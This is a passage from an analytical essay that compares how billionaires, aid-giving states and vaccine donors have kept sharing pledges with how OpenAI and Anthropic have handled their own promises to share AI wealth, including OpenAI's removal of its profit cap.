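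Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, left the Giving Pledge more quietly. His letter disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024 without public explanation, according to Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*. In 2025 Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, announced that he was "amending" his commitment so that he could fund his own research institute. Collins and colleagues had estimated his gifts so far at just over $1 billion, about 0.6% of his $162 billion fortune.

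Reputation was probably one of the main motives for signing. Melinda French Gates has acknowledged that some people join "because it looks good" (The Chronicle of Philanthropy). That motive weakens if leaving begins to look good too. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) welcomed the departures, so a signer who wants to leave can now expect approval from some people he respects. An AI winner that wanted to drop its pledge might similarly look for admirers who thought the pledge was a mistake.

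### Half the rate of the ten richest Americans

In Bostrom and colleagues' example, paying everyone $40,000 a year would take 5% of a much larger world economy. In a footnote, they defend that percentage as modest because it is half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans were giving in 2018, which would put that average at 10%. They cite no source for the figure.

The footnote's claim about average giving is not true today. In February 2026, Warren Buffett, at about 30%, was the only one of the 12 richest Americans who had given away more than 10% of his wealth, according to *Forbes* figures in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. Musk had given 0.06%, Larry Ellison about 0.6% and Jeff Bezos about 2%. Even if the other six people in the top ten had each given 10%, the average would be 9.3%, and most of them have probably given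 much less. The footnote may have been roughly right in 2018, when Bill Gates and Buffett were both near the top of the list and could raise the average on their own.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of rate. *Forbes* compares everything a person has ever given with what that person owns, whereas Bostrom and colleagues' 5% is a share of each year's output. America's 50 biggest donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025. Only 19 of them were among the 400 richest Americans (Fortune, 2026). Even if the 400 had given all of it, the gifts would have equalled only about 1.6% of the $1.4 trillion that their fortunes gained in the year to September 2026. By this standard, 5% a year would be a very high rate for the richest people.

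The richest Americans have also given away a smaller share of their wealth as they have become richer. In 2023 the 400 richest had given more than $250 billion over their lifetimes, or just under 6% of their combined wealth, according to ThinkAdvisor (2023). By September 2026 the share was 4%, according to a *Forbes* article linked in Mark (2026), *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire*. Their wealth had grown by $1.4 trillion, or 21%, in one year, which implies that they owned about $8 trillion and had given away about $320 billion. The amount given rose while the percentage fell, as in the experiments with larger prizes.

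*Forbes* counts only money that has reached charities, which leaves out money still in donors' foundations. It also can't count anonymous gifts, but these would have to be enormous to change the overall result. On one recent list, reposted by Graphic Online, 74% of the 400 had given away less than 5% of their wealth, and only eleven had given 20% or more.

### Ten per cent of a salary

Giving What We Can, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in Oxford in 2009, asks people to give at least 10% of their income for the rest of their working lives to charities they consider highly effective. This pledge is also unenforceable. Roughly 10,000 people have taken it, and most of them are not rich. Unlike Buffett, someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives away $5,000 will notice the difference.

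Members of Giving What We Can record their donations voluntarily. In its evaluation of 2020 to 2022, the organization found that the proportion who did so fell as the years passed, but those who kept recording gave more, so average recorded giving per member did not fall. A small minority of large donors gave much of the money, so the average doesn't show that most members kept their promise. But some of those who stopped recording may have kept giving.

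These records show that people can keep a pledge for years even when they feel its cost, but not whether people on ordinary salaries keep their word more often than billionaires do. Paying every year out of income may help, because a member who gives 10% of each salary can't fall far behind without noticing, whereas a billionaire can put off the whole sum for decades while it grows. The members also joined because they wanted to give, and they found a community that shares that wish, but a company might pledge to share mainly to attract staff or calm a government.

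### Seven-tenths of one per cent

In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly asked each economically advanced country to raise its official aid to 0.7% of national income by the middle of the decade. That is less than six months of growth for a country whose economy grows by 1.5% a year. Most donor countries accepted the target, though the United States never did. The resolution called only for their best efforts to reach it.

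Sweden and the Netherlands reached the 0.7% target in the mid-1970s, and Norway and Denmark soon followed, but most countries never have. The official count is kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its members gave $212 billion in aid in 2024, or 0.33% of their combined income. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark gave more than 0.7%. If all the donors had met the target, aid would have been about $450 billion.

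Rich states did little better at keeping a promise with a deadline. In 2005 the fifteen countries that were in the European Union before it expanded east promised to give 0.7% of national income in aid by 2015. Five of them did: Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Austria, which was about as rich per person as Britain, reached half the target. Governments that fell short usually blamed the financial crisis and the state of their budgets.

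Britain went further and wrote the target into law in 2015, but under that law a minister who misses it only has to explain why to Parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic, and called the cut temporary. In February 2025 it announced a further cut, in stages, to 0.3% by 2027. It chose to spend the money on defence instead, even though the average Briton was somewhat richer than in 2013, when the country first met the target.

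In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, after cancelling most of its programmes. Germany and France were also cutting aid, and the OECD expected the total to fall by between 9% and 17% that year. The United States had never accepted the target, so its cuts didn't break that promise, but they did put smaller ones in doubt. President Biden's administration had pledged about $1.6 billion over five years to Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the new health secretary, announced that the United States would contribute no more until Gavi did more to earn public trust on vaccine safety. The pledge came to about a thousandth of 1% of American output each year, so its cost can hardly have been the reason. The administration had changed, and the new one disapproved of Gavi.

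### Doses promised and doses delivered

During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries promised vaccines to poor ones. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them, aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. At a summit that June, the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, promised to share 870 million. By October, rich countries had promised 1.8 billion doses in all, and the People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, calculated that they had delivered 261 million, or 14%. The United States had delivered 16% of what it had promised, Britain about 10% and Canada 8%. Countries still had months to meet these promises, so the figures are better evidence of delay than of bad faith.

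The doses were extremely cheap. The United States bought 500 million of them for donation at about $7 each, a total of $3.5 billion, or 0.015% of its yearly output. But in early 2021 factories couldn't make enough vaccine for everyone, and no government could fix that immediately by spending more, so sending a dose abroad meant that a voter at home had to wait for one. India, whose largest manufacturer was supposed to make many of COVAX's doses, stopped exporting them when infections surged there. Later in the year, rich countries kept stocks for booster shots.

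Many donations then arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates. In December 2021, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason, according to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. COVAX shipped its billionth dose in January 2022. Supply overtook demand during that year, and by the time the scheme closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses, including many it bought itself.

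The same governments that hoarded vaccine when it was scarce gave it away once they had more than they could use, which is some of the best evidence for the argument from abundance. But people needed the doses most during the shortage, and many had died or caught the disease by the time the vaccine became plentiful. A winner that shared only what it had left over might also keep its promises late. If it had promised medicine for a disease that was killing people now, the delay would matter more than the eventual quantity.

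### Whether richer givers deliver more

| Pledge | What keeping it takes | What givers have delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Pledge, living American signers of 2010 who are still billionaires | 50% of wealth, by death | 17.8% of wealth so far |
| Giving Pledge, American signers who have died | 50% of wealth | 43% on average, with 8 of 22 paying in full |
| Giving What We Can | 10% of income every year | Steady average giving, with fewer people reporting it |
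| United Nations aid target | 0.7% of national income every year | 0.33% in 2024 |
| Rich countries' vaccine donations | For the United States, 0.015% of a year's output per 500 million doses | 14% of the doses by October 2021 |

The vaccine donors and aid donors made the pledges that cost them the least, but they don't have the best records, which suggests that a low cost isn't enough to make givers keep their promises. But the table compares very different promises, and a fairer test would compare givers who made the same promise.

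The Giving Pledge signers who have fulfilled it are mostly among the poorer ones. The Arnolds have less than $3 billion left, whereas the average living signer from 2010 who is still a billionaire has $28 billion. Collins and colleagues identify seven signers who have probably dropped below a billion dollars largely through giving, and many of those who dropped off the list had only just qualified as billionaires. This pattern is partly due to the giving itself, since a signer who gave away nine-tenths of a large fortune would now be among the poorer ones. But that doesn't explain Ellison or Musk, whose fortunes have grown enormously and whose recorded gifts are a tiny fraction of them.

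The record of countries is more mixed. Norway and Luxembourg are among the richest countries per person and give the largest shares of their income in aid, while the poorer members of the OECD's group of donors tend to give much less. This fits the argument from abundance. But the United States is richer per person than Sweden and gave 0.22% of its income in 2024, while Sweden gave 0.79%. Donors also haven't become more generous as they have grown richer. They gave about 0.5% of their combined income in the early 1960s, when the average American was less than a third as rich as today. The share fell to around 0.2% by the late 1990s and has never returned to its earlier level.

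People who sign pledges also differ from those who don't. The 2010 signers have given a much larger share of their wealth than the 400 richest Americans as a group, even allowing for the money in foundations that *Forbes* leaves out. The pledge may have led them to give more, or generous people may have been more likely to sign it. George Soros never signed and has given away 76% of his wealth, more than twice Buffett's percentage, according to Fortune (2026). If the winner of a race to build advanced AI had pledged under pressure, it might act more like the rest of the 400 than like the signers.

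All these givers also had something to lose by refusing. Billionaires get tax deductions for donating, and they need governments and customers to tolerate their fortunes. Countries that cut aid lose influence to rivals. An AI winner would have fewer such reasons to give, so these records may make it look more reliable than it would be.

These cases may understate how much an AI winner would share, because none of the givers had astronomical wealth. A fortune of $1 trillion is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, and governments always have hospitals, pensions and armies to pay for. Perhaps people start to give more freely at some level of wealth that nobody has reached, but there is little sign that they do so as their fortunes grow from $1 billion to several hundred billion.

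Both groups do give something, however. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, and rich countries already give about three times that share in aid. A winner that rich could therefore end poverty by giving the same share as they do, if the money reached the poor. In 2024, donor countries spent about 13% of official aid at home, on housing and feeding refugees.

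## What AI companies have done with their own pledges to share

The companies most likely to produce an AI winner have pledged to share. None has won yet, so no pledge has fully come due. But OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic are far richer than when they first made their pledges, and OpenAI has already replaced its most generous pledge.

### OpenAI's charter and the 100-fold cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it said it wanted the benefits of AI to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter doesn't mention even distribution, so OpenAI could keep this promise while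 some people gained far more than others.

OpenAI also made a promise in the charter that could have lost it the race to build AGI. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself which projects qualified.

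By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company that could take money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and everything above the cap would go to its nonprofit (OpenAI 2019). TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, and it expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

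For an outright winner, this pledge went much further than the Windfall Clause, because the nonprofit would get all profits above OpenAI's cap, while the Windfall Clause never takes more than half of any slice of profits. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, guessed that OpenAI planned to pay investors a tiny fraction of an enormous fortune and give out the rest as a basic income. He thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, though OpenAI never made clear how the nonprofit would spend the money.

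### How the cap came off

OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then, apparently for new investments, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects the known terms. In 2023 the press reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 1,540 times after 15 years.

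In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed a new structure. The company explained in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional shares. The following May, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would remove the cap. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that demand for AI tools was much greater than expected, and that more capital would help OpenAI buy other companies.

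OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and the remaining 47% belonged to staff and other investors. All shareholders now own the same ordinary shares, with no limit on returns. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

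### A very large profit under the old terms and the new

Suppose investors had put in $100 million with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and another $50 billion with an average cap of 6 times. These figures are invented, because the real caps are mostly secret. Under the old terms, investors and staff could receive at most $310 billion ($10 billion plus $300 billion). The table shows what the nonprofit would get from all the profit OpenAI ever paid out, assuming investors were paid first and ignoring the warrant.

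| Total profit paid out | Old terms, fixed cap | Old terms, cap rising 20% a year for 15 years | New terms, 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $690 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99.7 trillion | $95.2 trillion | $26 trillion |

Assuming the cap under the old terms was fixed, the nonprofit does better under the new terms if total profits stay below about $420 billion. Above that, it does increasingly worse as profits grow. If profits totaled $100 trillion, investors and staff would have received $310 billion, or 0.3%, under the old terms, and would receive $74 trillion under the new ones.

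The Foundation therefore gave up most of its claim on an enormous fortune in return for more money in less extreme cases, a trade a charity might sensibly want. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrived. The nonprofit has said it will start by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. But the argument from abundance is about the bottom row of the table, where the nonprofit's share fell from nearly everything to about a quarter.

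The warrant would make up some of the difference, but OpenAI has said only that the extra shares would be "significant". If OpenAI were worth $100 trillion, those shares would have to raise the Foundation's stake to more than 99% to match the old terms. The Foundation's percentage stake also shrinks whenever OpenAI issues new shares to others.

### Two attorneys general and a lawsuit

OpenAI first planned to separate the business completely from the nonprofit. It dropped that plan in May 2025 and finished the restructuring only after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Taylor acknowledges that OpenAI made several changes because of those talks.

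Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, found that the Foundation had kept real powers. It can block the release of a model on safety grounds, and only its board can appoint the company's directors. But in a letter before the deal was final, the campaigners had warned that the public would lose a legal protection. The old company's operating agreement put the charitable mission ahead of investors, and they argued that the new company's directors would by default have no such duty.

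Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had paid for. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to pause OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and the company completed it that October.

The Foundation therefore kept its powers partly because state officials could have acted against OpenAI. Because outside enforcement played a part, we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have kept as much of its promise voluntarily.

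### From stepping aside to "a personal AGI"

In April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, which leaves out the old charter's promise to help a rival that is close to success. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise. Altman didn't explain the omission, although he wrote that OpenAI would be open about when and why its principles changed.

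Competition is the obvious explanation. When OpenAI was a small research group in 2018, helping another project would have meant abandoning some experiments, but by 2026 it would have meant abandoning a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In February 2026, under similar pressure, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its systems became too dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's later stock-market filing to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

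OpenAI's newer sharing promises are broad but hard to check. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, say they want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, and that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity it creates. The first promise would give people access to a service that OpenAI would still run. The second specifies no amount and offers only an opportunity to get a share.

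Altman also suggests in his principles that governments may need "new economic models" so that everyone can share in the gains. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one in June 2026, a national wealth fund. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) linked his proposal to growing public discontent with AI. A government can create such a fund only while it can still make AI companies pay into it.

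### Eighty per cent of a growing fortune

In January 2026, Dario Amodei and his six co-founders at Anthropic promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei had already made a 10% pledge. Each co-founder was worth about $3.7 billion at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic sold shares to the public that November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The founders' 1.69 billion shares were then worth about $140 billion, or an average of $20 billion per founder. If all seven gave away 80% at that price, each would have about $4 billion left, slightly more than they had when they made the promise.

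Anthropic's founders have not withdrawn their giving pledge or reduced the percentage. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic restated the pledge in October, in the filing companies make before selling shares. The restated pledge covers 80% of the founders' "personal equity in Anthropic" rather than 80% of their wealth. The two amounts are probably close for now, but could differ a great deal if the founders later made money elsewhere.

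In the same filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, adds that the founders have not settled when they will give, how much each time, or to whom. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering. The 80% pledge is therefore like the Giving Pledge in its first months, with generous terms, signers who sound sincere, and almost no record of payment.

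### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic separately committed 5% of its shares to a new fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund might support charities or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The committed shares were worth about $74 billion in late November. The board may add another 2% of shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline.

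How generous that is depends on what counts as a 50% rise. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable, measuring each rise from the level of the last one would lead to five additions, and the fund would own 15%. Counting each rise as half of the original baseline would lead to eighteen additions, and the fund would own 41%. The company has said it will publish more about these milestones.

Either way, the promised share rises as the company grows, as it does under the Windfall Clause. But the board can decline each addition without breaking its promise, because it promised only to consider one. Anthropic also owns the fund, so it has not really given the shares away, and it has set no timetable for spending the money.

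Anthropic's staff may be bound more tightly. About half of them are in a programme where the company adds one or three shares for every share they pledge to charity. Canelakes cites an estimate that these pledges and matches, together with the fund, were worth $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. A few days later, at $87.64 a share, they were worth $144 billion. Some of the shares are in donor-advised funds. Donors have already given up what they put in these accounts, but there is no deadline for passing the money on.

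Anthropic has pledged smaller sums in cash, including $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship at nonprofits and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Together they come to less than 0.03% of the company's value. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that he was hopeful but would not get too excited until he saw evidence of "what's actually happening" (ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026)).

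### Most of the money and none of the votes

Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares without losing their say in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a special share held by a company the founders own carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no claim on profits. A founder needs to keep only 2% of their original stake to help decide how to cast those votes. If all seven kept only that much, they would own about $2.8 billion of a $1.5 trillion company, or 0.2%, and still have the majority vote.

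The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents it as a way to keep the company to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company anyway, because they can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The Trust would gain power once enough founders had left.

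This arrangement limits the founders, and few companies of any size have accepted anything like it. But neither the public nor the people who might receive the money choose the trustees. The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Anthropic was trying to win public favour "while still holding control". The founders have promised to give away most of their income from AI but haven't promised to give up any of their votes, as one would expect if a growing fortune makes money easier to share but not control.

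### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

As far as is publicly known, no AI company has signed the Windfall Clause, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have not promised the public a set share of their profits.

Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that the motto had no legal force and that critics accuse the company of abandoning it. Google DeepMind has given away some valuable results, including predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to the public good as well as profit, but it had given up that status by May 2024.

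Meta gave away some of its AI capability, which the other companies mostly kept, by letting anyone download its Llama models and run them independently. Its CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that this openness was good for Meta and for the world. A year later he wrote that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone but would have to be careful about which models it released openly, because of new safety concerns. Meta had never promised to release everything, but it became less enthusiastic about sharing its models as they became more capable.

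### Did the prize grow too large, or was money too short?

OpenAI's cap is the best test so far of what happens to a generous pledge as the money at stake grows, and people interpret the result in two ways. Some think OpenAI promised away a fortune that nobody expected, then took much of it back when the fortune became likely. That would count heavily against the argument from abundance. Others think OpenAI was too poor to keep the promise, because it had to raise enormous sums to keep competing and investors would not provide them under a cap. A winner would have no such need, so on this view the argument remains untested.

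The timing fits the first reading. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less when the first investors bought in, their stakes would have reached the 100-fold cap at a valuation of about $300 billion or less, ignoring later share issues. By October 2025 the company was worth $500 billion. OpenAI removed the cap around when it would have started to limit those investors' returns.

OpenAI was also raising record sums at about that time, which fits the second reading as well. Evidence about whether investors would have refused to pay is more useful. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to take part because of its unusual structure. But according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, Bloomberg had earlier reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors had offered more than OpenAI wanted to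 take. Both could be true, since some investors may have declined while others offered more than enough.

A 2025 disclosure by the Japanese investor SoftBank is firmer evidence of need. SoftBank said it could cut a planned $40 billion investment in OpenAI to as little as $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year, so OpenAI stood to lose money it was counting on.

The need for new capital doesn't explain as easily why the old investors benefited too. Those who invested in 2019 had already handed over their money, so lifting their cap did not by itself raise any more. One investor told the press there was a lot of talk of a change "so we're not capped on our upside". But OpenAI may have needed existing investors to agree to the new structure, and some of them gave something up. Microsoft, which had reportedly been entitled to about 49% of profits until it reached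 its cap, took a 27% stake, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

OpenAI could also have kept a cap but set it much higher. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $500 billion would not reach a cap of 100 times their investment until the company was worth about $50 trillion. Most investors are surely paying for smaller outcomes than that, so such a cap should have deterred few of them, though some might have disliked the complication. It would have preserved the public's claim on the kind of fortune an outright winner would have. OpenAI offered the warrant instead, on terms it has not fully published.

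Scarcity therefore seems to explain why OpenAI stopped capping new investors' returns at a few times their money. It explains less well why OpenAI gave up the claim on the very largest profits, which looks more like what happens when people start to take the prospect of huge profits seriously. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much each motive mattered.

Anthropic complicates the first reading, because it made larger promises as its prize grew. It still needed money. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its pledges were easier for investors to accept than a cap would have been, because the 5% fund dilutes their shares slightly and the 80% comes from the founders' own wealth. New promises also bring goodwill and recruits immediately, and Anthropic announced the fund a month before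 it sold shares to the public.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test of Anthropic's mission will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". According to the argument from abundance, that never happens for somebody rich enough. Anthropic's founders will soon have the chance to show that this is true. The company may need every dollar it can raise, but the founders personally do not, and they would still be billionaires with the same voting power after giving away 80% of their shares. The last restrictions on selling or giving away those shares end by November 2027.
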